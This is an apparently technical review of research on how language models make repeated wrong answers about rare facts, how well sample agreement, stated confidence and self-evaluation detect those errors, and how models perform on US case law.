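Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, made the most systematic study of repeated errors, which they call self-consistent errors. When a model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as repeated only if all 15 meant the same as the original, so a wrong answer that came up in 14 of the 15 samples counted as varying.

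They applied this definition to nine post-trained models, five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, using questions from TriviaQA and SciQ. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. For example, if a small model makes 300 varying errors and 50 repeated ones, and a large model makes 100 and 50, the repeated share rises from 14% to 33%.

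The number of repeated errors can stay level across model sizes even if the errors themselves change. A larger model could correct some repeated errors but consistently give the same wrong answer to other questions where a smaller model's answers varied.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well several signals separate right answers from each type of error. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both sets of questions.

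| Signal | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Mean token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's low AUROC on repeated errors follows almost directly from how those errors are defined. If all samples agree, the entropy is 0, and a right answer can at best tie with that, so the AUROC can't be much above 0.5. (It can be slightly above because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples, while the definition uses fifteen.) The low scores therefore confirm that they selected the errors that sampling misses. They don't show how badly sampling does on a realistic mixture of errors, which depends on how common the repeated ones are.

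The P(True) result is more informative because the definition did not use the model's verdicts. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.33 to 0.47 for semantic entropy. On repeated errors, it still scored 0.68 to 0.75 on TriviaQA, but only 0.53 to 0.66 on SciQ. So a user who gets the same answer ten times can still learn something by asking the model whether that answer is true, at least on trivia. Tan and colleagues read P(True) from token probabilities, and counting verdicts would give a coarser score.

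Tan and colleagues did not sort the questions by popularity. SciQ covers school science, and most TriviaQA questions are about facts with at least 100 relevant documents in the training text, so the study mainly shows that models repeat errors on well-covered facts. They do not settle what causes the repeated errors, but suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. Misconceptions that most models share probably explain only a minority of these errors, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on just 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

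### Repeated errors on well-covered facts

Wrong answers can repeat even when the facts aren't rare. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, which are abundant in training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to it with five samples at temperature 0.7. The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 1.61. Nearly all answers repeated, whether right or wrong, and semantic entropy distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.58.

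A model can be confidently wrong even on a question it has repeatedly answered correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly at temperature 0 and in five further samples. They then asked the same questions inside a longer prompt, and some of the answers became wrong. In one version of the prompt, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, two students work through a test. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it, depending on the model and the measure of confidence.

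Confident errors recurred across the two prompts more often than chance would predict. For the post-trained Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, 19% of the errors that were confident by semantic entropy under either prompt were confident under both, compared with 7% for randomly chosen errors. When Simhi and colleagues withheld uncertain answers to filter out errors, the filter based on varied samples let more errors through than filters based on token probability or output entropy.

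Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out errors that come from ignorance, which probably include most errors on long-tail facts. Their results still suggest that a user should reword a question as well as repeat it, because the model's answer changed with the surrounding text. *HACK* (2025), which also sorts errors by knowledge and certainty, cites earlier work in which paraphrases of one question got both right and wrong answers. Rewording should help less when the model never learned the fact, since every paraphrase may produce the same fallback guess.

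Repeated errors were also a minority in at least one direct count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the post-trained Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a set of questions written from Wikipedia passages. This counts only identical wording, so the share of errors with the same meaning in every sample is probably higher.

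### Popular names in place of obscure ones

If a model replaces an unknown answer with a famous one, its guesses will cluster. Ni and colleagues found signs of this in a 2025 study of films, songs and basketball players. When a model was wrong, the director, performer or city it named was often covered in more language editions of Wikipedia than the correct one, and tended to appear in fewer articles with the subject of the question. For GPT-3.5 on basketball players, accuracy fell slightly as the named city became better known (a correlation of −0.16), but the correlation was weakly positive for the other two models. Ni and colleagues suggest that models learn frequent answers and then overuse them in similar contexts. Other researchers have seen the same tendency in multiple-choice questions, where models wrongly choose famous options, and in law, where they over-report the most prominent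 courts.

Substitution alone doesn't make agreement misleading, because a calibrated model would also give popular answers in place of correct ones. The model in the Norwegian example should answer "Oslo" every time at temperature 0, since Oslo is its best guess. Whenever that answer is wrong, the true birthplace is a smaller, less popular city. An error analysis like that of Ni and colleagues would look the same whether the model gave Oslo the correct probability of 50% or an inflated 95%. Telling these cases apart would require checking whether Oslo is right as often as it appears in the samples.

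Knowledge overshadowing may explain why a model would give the popular answer more often than it should. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the idea that a common part of a question can outweigh a rarer part. For example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea may answer "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" outweighs "singer". The paper tests for this by deleting the rarer part of the question. If the model's probabilities hardly change, it was ignoring that part.

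Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch on artificial text containing two sets of statements that shared many of their words. One set was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. They then gave the model the beginning of a rare statement and recorded how often it produced the ending of the common one, relative to how often it completed the common statement correctly. This rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets:

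R = α log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. As the rare set's distinguishing words lose their influence, the model's probabilities approach what the shared words alone predict. For an obscure handball player, the fallback distribution would then be whatever "handball player", "born" and perhaps the nationality suggest.

The effect depends on relative frequency, so a much more common related fact can displace even one that appears hundreds of times. The effect also grew with the logarithm of model size, which could be one reason why repeated errors don't decline in larger models, though the artificial text used here is very different from real facts. In a separate test, Zhang, Li and colleagues had two models choose the answer most consistent with their other samples. This did worse than taking the single most likely answer in 9 of 14 comparisons,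 and they suggest that it may reinforce the bias toward popular knowledge. Many of the questions were about altered proverbs or facts that contradict the prompt, so the test is only indirect evidence about rare facts.

A user without access to probabilities could try a crude version of the deletion test by asking where "a Norwegian handball player" was born and comparing the samples with those for the named player. If the two sets look alike, the name probably contributed little, and agreement among the samples isn't evidence about this player in particular. None of these experiments tried this using only the sampled text.

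Evidence about the newest models is thinner. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) described a person or product by one fact, without the name, and asked models to pick another fact about the same subject from several options. For little-known entertainers, removing the name cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from about 78% to 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from about 78% to 62%. Without the name, the two models scored 95% and 99% on famous entertainers, so popularity still matters a great deal for leading models. But the test removes the name, while overshadowing occurs when a name is present but has too little influence. *ShadowBench* also can't show whether these models repeat their errors on rare facts, because Maharjan and Liu reported how much accuracy varied across five runs but not whether the same errors recurred. They didn't measure confidence.

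### Where on the popularity scale errors repeat

Two studies come closer to an answer, but their results differ. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted a wrong answer as confident if the average probability of its tokens was at least 95%. The pretrained models each made 38 to 104 such errors, and the post-trained versions each made 560 to 2,061. On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month.

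For 68.4% of their confident errors, the post-trained models gave the same wrong name in all ten samples at temperature 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, voting among ten samples removed only 6.8% of confident errors and kept 97% of right answers. This suggests that models often repeat their wrong answers about rare facts, at least after post-training.

One reason is the form of training known as direct preference optimisation. It uses pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one to the other, and minimises

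loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a positive constant and Δ is how much training has increased the preferred answer's log-probability relative to that of the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so the training always pushes to widen the gap, even if the pair concerns a person about whom the model knows nothing. When the researchers ran this training on Mistral 7B for ten passes through the data, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and were still at 2,137 after ten. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. This kind of training can therefore sharpen a model's guesses without adding knowledge.

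Confident errors were still a minority, making up 1,366 of the post-trained Mistral 7B's 12,971 errors (about 11%) in the main comparison. If 68.4% of them repeated, then at least about 7% of all its errors did, since less confident errors can repeat too. The paper also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in pretrained models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with these error counts, or with the high scores that Tan and colleagues found on varying errors, unless it covers only confident errors or most of the less confident errors also repeated.

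Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found much less sign of clustering among the rarest subjects. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences built from Wikidata, such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the connections that carry information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed the error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. For example, "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace is an associated error, since he lived there and the two names often appear together.

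| Llama 3 8B, by page views of the subject | Right | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Probability was spread over many answers for unassociated errors but concentrated for associated errors, much as it was for right answers. About 1 error in 95 was associated for the least popular subjects, compared with about 3 in 10 for the most popular. If associated errors are the ones that repeat, sampled answers should vary more on rare facts than on common ones.

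Token probability separated Llama's right answers from its unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86, but the AUROC for associated errors was 0.49. Page views alone reached 0.87 on unassociated errors, so token probability may have done well there mostly because right answers tend to be about popular subjects. Its performance among equally obscure subjects is unknown.

The method may also undercount associated errors, because Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average for right answers, and many right answers would fall below it. Unassociated errors can also repeat. A model that ignores the name and says "Oslo" for every Norwegian athlete makes an unassociated error each time it is wrong, with high agreement.

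The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because they measure errors differently. *The Alignment Paradox* counts errors with very high token probability, mostly after post-training, while Cheang and colleagues classify errors by whether they depend on the subject's name. A peak in confident errors between 10 and 10,000 page views would also fit the idea that models repeat themselves most about half-known people. But that range is very wide, and some of PopQA's 16 relations have answers that are easier to guess than others. A band of obscure subjects with many questions about countries would show more repeated errors than one with many questions about authors, even if rarity had no effect of its own.

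### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how often wrong answers repeat as a function of how often the fact appears in the training text, with the type of answer held fixed. Researchers could do this with a model whose training text is public. They could take one relation, such as a person's birthplace, and count the passages that mention both the person and the place. They could then ask about people with 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 such passages, draw perhaps 30 samples per question at temperature 1, and report the share of errors in each group that repeat. Asking for the same people's birthdays would show how much repetition depends on the type of answer, and testing both the pretrained and post-trained versions of the model would show how much it depends on post-training.

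Fallback distributions predict that wrong birthdays will vary at every frequency and that wrong birthplaces will often match. If the share of repeated errors on birthplaces were highest for people with zero passages, agreement would be the weakest signal where users need it most. If the share peaked at two or five passages, agreement would work better for people with no passages than for those with a few. If the share were the same at every frequency, the type of answer would matter more than rarity, and users should trust ten matching dates far more than ten matching cities.

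## Is a rare fact missing, or stored and hard to recall?

A model can give the wrong birthplace for an obscure handball player because it never learned the town, or because it learned the town but fails to recall it. Low confidence is appropriate either way, since the answer is probably wrong. If the model has stored the fact, rewording the question or letting the model reason first may bring it out; otherwise, the user has to look it up elsewhere.

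In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that when the strongest models got a fact from Wikipedia wrong, they had usually learned it but failed to recall it. Early studies of long-tail facts mostly took wrong answers as a sign that the model hadn't learned the fact.

### Two tests for each fact

The study took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each fact, and an automatic check against web search discarded any fact whose questions had more than one possible answer.

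Two of the ten questions test storage. The model gets the article's text up to where Paterson's name would appear, and either continues the text or answers a question about it. Four questions test recall without that text. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask the reverse question, which band Paterson formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

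Thirteen models answered every question eight times at temperature 1, both with and without reasoning before the answer, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. The grade g(q) of a question is the share of its answers that were right, ignoring the few that were only partly right or gave no answer. The two definitions are

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions

known: g(q) > 0.5 on all four recall questions

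The model answers the storage questions without reasoning, so it can't work out an answer it doesn't store. A fact is missing if the model doesn't encode it, unrecalled if the model encodes it but doesn't know it, and recalled if the model both encodes and knows it.

| Model | Missing | Unrecalled, even after reasoning | Recalled only after reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
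| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The rows leave out the 1% or less of facts that a model answered after reasoning without passing a storage test. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of them and GPT-5 about a third. GPT-5 had stored about three quarters of the facts it still couldn't recall after reasoning. Among the Gemma models, greater size mainly reduced the share of missing facts, while the share of stored but unrecalled facts rose.

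Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. In the leading models, the recall gap often exceeded 25 points. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in every model except the three smallest Gemma models.

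### How much the result covers

Every fact came from the opening of a Wikipedia article. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text, and other websites often copy these openings. Even the least-viewed fifth of the facts is about people and things that have their own article. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts as relatively prominent and warn that the result may not hold elsewhere. A player's birthplace that appears only on a club's website could well be missing from the same models.

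The definitions also make storage easier to pass than recall. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question about a fact correctly, whatever the wording. It has an 81% chance of passing each question by getting at least five of eight answers right. It passes at least one of the two storage questions 96% of the time, but all four recall questions only 42% of the time. The fact would therefore count as unrecalled more than half the time, even though all the questions were equally hard.

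How much this matters depends on how many facts lie in that middle range. *HACK* tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each question six times, and fewer than 6% of questions got both right and wrong answers. Its sampling was less random, though, which makes such mixtures rarer.

The reverse questions affect measured recall more. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74% when it ran the other way, but only 65% when it had to answer both correctly. Someone who asks questions only in the article's direction would therefore encounter an unrecalled fact about one time in six, not one in three. The finding that the models store the facts depends less on how the test is scored. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues required almost every answer to a storage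 question to be right.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the two kinds of error differ. *HACK* separated questions that a model never answered correctly from questions that it always answered correctly until a change in the surrounding prompt led to an error. Shifting the model's internal activity toward the pattern typical of right answers corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions it had otherwise answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it never answered correctly. Some of the facts it never gave may still be stored, since six failed attempts at a plain question don't show that a fact is missing.

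### What each signal should show

Calderon and colleagues measured whether answers were right, not how confident the models were, so the table below is an inference from their categories and the earlier experiments with confidence signals.

| Signal | Missing fact | Unrecalled fact | Recalled fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | Low if many answers are plausible, high if one default answer dominates | Much the same, but the right answer appears in some samples | High |
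| Stated confidence | Low if the name is unfamiliar | Often too high, because the name and topic are familiar | High |
| Self-evaluation | Reflects only how plausible the answer is | May reject a wrong answer or recognise the right one | High |

Agreement between samples can be almost the same whether a fact is missing or stored but hard to recall. Suppose the Norwegian handball player from the earlier example comes from Hamar, one of the small towns to which the model gave 1%. When the model lacked the fact, Oslo led with 50% and the chance that two samples match was 0.30. A model that stores the fact but recalls it weakly might give Hamar 10% and reduce the other shares in proportion. Oslo would still lead with 45%, and the chance of a match would be 0.26, slightly lower than for the model that lacks the fact.

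The two cases differ in which towns appear in the samples. Ten samples include Hamar at least once 65% of the time if the model stores the fact, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Agreement doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on how often answers repeat. If the model can recognise Hamar as the right answer, a user could ask it whether each sampled town is correct and find the right answer even when few samples give it. This takes at least one extra call per town.

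A model's stated confidence may mostly reflect whether a name is familiar, as the features that Ferrando and colleagues found inside Gemma suggest. If so, it could be least reliable on facts that are stored but not recalled, and people the model only partly knows would have many such facts.

One kind of error doesn't fit the table. If several websites in a model's training data give the wrong birthplace, the model will fail the storage test, so the fact counts as missing. But all three signals will probably be high, because the model has stored the wrong birthplace.

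### Recognising an answer the model can't produce

A model asked where the player comes from has to pick Hamar out of every town in Norway with only his name as a cue, whereas a model asked whether he comes from Hamar also has the town as a cue and only has to judge whether the two belong together. This extra cue could make self-evaluation better than sampling on unrecalled facts, just as the article's text helps a model in the storage test.

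The reverse questions are the best evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. On the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but can't always produce the answer when asked in the less usual direction.

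Multiple choice is easier than self-evaluation, however, because it shows the model the right answer next to three wrong ones. A user who asks the model to check "Oslo" shows it only the wrong answer, which it has just produced and presumably rates as plausible. To reject it, the model must either recall Hamar or notice that nothing connects the player with Oslo. Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores, since a model that settles on one option in all eight attempts is right a quarter of the time by luck. Tan and colleagues tested something closer to what a user would do and found that P(True) is still somewhat informative on repeated errors, but their questions were not about rare facts.

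Recognition also depends on the order of the names. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) studied relations that hold in both directions (being married, being siblings, sharing a border and being twin towns). The researchers counted how often each name occurs in Dolma, the 11-terabyte public corpus used to train the OLMo models, and asked the models yes-or-no questions in both orders. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego.

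In general, the models recognised a fact more often when the frequent name came first than when the rare one did, with no significant difference when both names were frequent. He and colleagues tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact and counted the fact as recognised if any combination got a yes, so an unfamiliar spelling probably doesn't explain the gap.

A bias toward "yes" might explain the result. The test used only true statements, so a model that agrees more readily when a sentence opens with a famous name would produce the same result without recognising the facts. Either way, the order matters for self-evaluation on long-tail facts, where the question usually starts with the obscure name. A user could ask for the verdict in both orders and distrust it if the two differ, though He and colleagues did not test one-directional relations such as birthplace.

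### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers helps most with facts it has encoded but can't recall directly. In models trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of these facts, compared with 5% to 20% of facts that were not encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of encoded facts by 20 points for the least popular pages and 11 points for the most popular, which cut the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5.

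Reasoning helps with these facts, which is odd because none of them needs several steps of logic. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two mechanisms. First, the extra text gives the model more computation before it must answer, whatever the text is about. Second, the model can write down related facts that lead it to the right one. But if it invents any of those related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. For example, when asked about an obscure player, a model could invent a club and then answer with that club's town.

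Reasoning should also change how often a model's samples agree. Models trained to reason gave the right answer in more of their eight samples when they reasoned, so their samples should agree more often on the facts that reasoning recovers. The Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reasoned only because the prompt told them to. With reasoning, they were more likely to get at least one sample right but less likely to get nearly all of them right, so their samples could agree less often on facts they had been answering reliably.

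In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) measured how the length of a model's reasoning affects its stated confidence. They gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" when it stopped early. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning, which together use about as much text as one answer with a couple of hundred tokens of reasoning. The table shows the results for the factual questions.

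| Signal | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |

Most of the advantage of sampling over stated confidence disappeared once both methods used a similar amount of computation. Reasoning hardly changed accuracy on these questions, so confidence improved without the model recovering many facts. Across all 270 questions, average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. This ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably, but a wrong answer with 80% confidence would still mislead most people.

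Podolak and Verma argue that the model's stated confidence summarises the alternatives that come up during reasoning, rather than reporting a confidence the model already had. They showed DeepSeek's reasoning, without the final answer, to GPT-4o mini and derived a confidence score from GPT-4o mini's predictions. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, that score had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

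The argument goes too far. An AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning is weak but better than guessing, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.57. GPT-4o mini may also have known some of the answers itself. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and exams, and were not sorted by popularity. If unrecalled facts are common on the long tail, reasoning should improve stated confidence there too by bringing up rival answers, whereas a model that lacks the fact can only list guesses.

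### Models differ in what they leave out

Models also differ in how readily they answer, so storage and recall don't fully determine what a user sees. This may be why, in *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 was more precise about obscure entities than about famous ones, while DeepSeek V3.2 was more precise about famous ones. The precision of Meta's Llama 4 Scout barely changed, from 43% for the most popular entities to 46% for the least popular, and it produced only about 9% of the known facts in every popularity band.

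When also asked about 100 entities that don't exist, GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek about 43 and Llama about 91. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, possibly because its developers trained it to be cautious. A model that leaves out facts it can't recall firmly can be more precise about obscure entities than about famous ones without having learned more about the obscure ones.

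More reasoning can make a model less cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest. At the highest setting it produced 31% of the known facts, up from 17% at the lowest, but its precision fell from 71% to 54%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little. Precision here is the share of statements supported by a collection of web documents, so some of the extra statements may be true but missing from that collection. This problem is probably worse for obscure entities.

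### Scoring the signals on sorted facts

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, have come closest to testing the signals on each kind of failure. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B answered wrongly, and asked each again in 30 paraphrases with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version got the right answer, the error was recoverable, which roughly corresponds to an unrecalled fact. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, it was persistent. (Kim and colleagues call persistent errors confabulations, the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for answers that vary at random.)

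Of the wrong answers, 62% were recoverable and 36% were persistent. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4%, and for 32% of the errors the model expressed doubt at least once. So these small models could often say they didn't know a fact that no rewording got them to recall, though a single such reply among all the versions was enough to count.

Seven uncertainty-based detectors, some of which read internal states, gave persistent errors a higher average score than recoverable ones, 0.54 against 0.43. This is expected if missing facts produce more uncertainty than facts that are stored but not recalled. But the detectors differed from each other by more than this gap, and they missed about a third of each kind of error. Once the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the few persistent errors that remained. Detectors that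 rely on the model's own words did worst on persistent errors, and those that read internal states did best.

Sorting errors into persistent and recoverable is too rough to settle whether a fact is missing or stored but hard to recall. Persistent errors include both missing facts and stored facts that no paraphrase elicited. Recoverable errors include lucky guesses. Gemma answered the typical recoverable question correctly in only 17% of paraphrases, and Llama in only 13%. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts 79% of the time.

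A better test would first use the storage and recall questions of Calderon and colleagues to sort facts into recalled, stored but not recalled, and missing, and then measure all three signals on the same facts. Researchers would draw ten samples, ask for a stated confidence and collect ten verdicts on the model's answer, with and without reasoning. They would then check how well each signal separates right answers about recalled facts from wrong answers about missing facts, and do the same for wrong answers about facts that are stored but not recalled. Both comparisons would hold answer type and subject popularity constant.

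The strongest models lack too few of the existing 2,150 facts for this test. Gemini 3 Pro lacked only about 34, and GPT-5 about 85. The test would need facts from local newspapers, club websites or court records, and ideally a model with public training text, so that researchers could confirm that a missing fact was absent from that text. The most important comparison would be on facts that are stored but not recalled. If self-evaluation rejects the wrong answers about those facts and sample agreement doesn't, a user should use extra calls to have the model judge its answer rather than draw more samples.

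## Do specialised professional questions behave like rare facts?

Most of the evidence so far concerns people, films and places. Lawyers, doctors and engineers ask models about other things, such as which judge wrote an opinion, what a word in a patient's notes means, or which version of a program introduced a feature. Some of these facts appear in very few documents, so a model could get them wrong for the same reason it gets a handball player's birthplace wrong. But professional questions can also be hard because they need several steps of reasoning, use familiar words in technical senses, or have answers that changed recently.

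The cause of an error matters when using a confidence signal, because a model will probably vary its guesses at a citation it never learned but keep repeating a rule it learned before the rule changed.

### Four models on American case law

The main evidence on law comes from models that are now obsolete. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on US federal court cases. They used 5,000 cases from each of three levels: the district courts (where most federal cases begin), the appeals courts above them, and the Supreme Court. Their more than 800,000 queries covered 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what legal principle it established.

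On questions with a checkable answer, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Refusals did not count as false, but they were rare on most questions.

Rarity clearly played a part. Dahl and colleagues measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases by how central each one is in the network of citations between cases. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. This is good evidence because the court and the kinds of question stay the same while prominence varies. Errors were also lowest for cases from the 1950s and 1960s and highest for the oldest and newest ones. But prominence doesn't explain everything. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on cases from the District of Columbia court, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential.

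When asked which court decided a case, GPT-4 was wrong on 0% of Supreme Court cases, 49% of appeals cases and 83% of district cases. This pattern is harder to interpret as an effect of popularity than it looks, because the prompt included the case's citation, and the abbreviation in a citation reveals the level of the court. There is one Supreme Court, 13 appeals courts and 94 district courts, so guessing at random among the courts at the right level would be correct 100%, 8% and 1% of the time. GPT-4 did better than that on appeals and district cases, but its 0% error rate on Supreme Court cases provides no information about what it knew of any of them.

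### Sample agreement on court cases

According to the paper's online appendix, Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by sample agreement, the share of ten answers at temperature 1 that matched the model's answer at temperature 0, so the results don't cover stated confidence. Pooled over the checkable questions, ECE was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and the models were always overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

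Dahl and colleagues write that calibration was worse for lower courts, but their figures for individual questions are mixed. The table shows GPT-4's results without worked examples in the prompt. The last column estimates mean agreement as accuracy plus the ECE, which should be roughly right if the model was always overconfident.

| Question | Court level | Wrong answers | ECE | Estimated mean agreement |
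|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | Supreme Court | 0% | 0.00 | 100% |
| | Appeals | 49% | 0.36 | 87% |
| | District | 83% | 0.13 | 30% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | Supreme Court | 80% | 0.44 | 64% |
| | Appeals | 95% | 0.35 | 40% |
| | District | 92% | 0.30 | 38% |

Agreement fell from higher to lower courts on both questions, so it did give some warning of unreliable answers. On the first question, GPT-4 was most overconfident about appeals courts, where it had 13 names to choose from and usually gave the same one. Its guesses varied more across the 94 district courts, and agreement was much closer to its low accuracy.

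On the second question, GPT-4 was most overconfident about the Supreme Court, the best-covered court. Just over a hundred people have served on it, and the models named some of them far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, both nineteenth-century justices. Models also substitute well-known answers in questions about films and basketball players, and this makes a model's samples agree.

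Citations behave more like birthdays, because they include a volume and page number, so a wrong guess could be almost anything. PaLM 2 gave the wrong citation for practically every appeals case, yet its ECE there was 0.004, which means that its ten samples almost never matched its first answer. Asking again would usually have exposed the error. Across all four models, ECE was lower for district courts than for the Supreme Court on citations, but higher on naming the court. The type of answer therefore seems to matter at least as much as the level of the court.

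Rescaling the confidence scores cut GPT-4's pooled ECE from 0.190 to 0.033 and Llama 2's from 0.421 to 0.035. Llama 2's improvement came from pushing all its scores below 30%, so no answer scored high enough to seem safe to use.

### Recognising a case and knowing about it

Dahl and colleagues also asked models whether cases were real, a simple form of self-evaluation. GPT-4 accepted 80% of real Supreme Court cases as real and none of the 1,000 invented ones. For district courts, it accepted 83% of real cases and 7% of invented ones. GPT-3.5 accepted between 66% and 97% of invented cases, depending on the court.

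They attribute GPT-4's good result on invented cases to a preference for denying that any case exists, but that preference alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 also confirmed four in five real cases. It could apparently recognise most real cases, although invented names such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong* may have been easy to spot.

Recognising a case did little to help GPT-4 get its details right. It recognised about 80% of the Supreme Court cases as real but named the wrong author for 80% of all the cases, so at least about 60% must have been both recognised and misattributed. This is what the familiarity view predicts about half-known subjects. When a lawyer asks a model whether a case exists, the reply may be informative on that point, but it doesn't support the rest of the answer.

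### Questions that need more than recall

Rarity is a poor explanation for failure on some legal questions. Dahl and colleagues gave the models pairs of Supreme Court cases and asked whether the later one agreed or disagreed with the earlier one. GPT-4 had an error rate of 46%, close to chance, and an ECE of 0.37, so its samples must have matched roughly nine times in ten. With two possible answers, chance alone would produce agreement about half the time.

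A model can fail this question because it doesn't know what the cases decided or because it can't compare two rulings. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. Either way, a user who trusted agreement would have made a serious mistake about some of the best-documented cases in American law.

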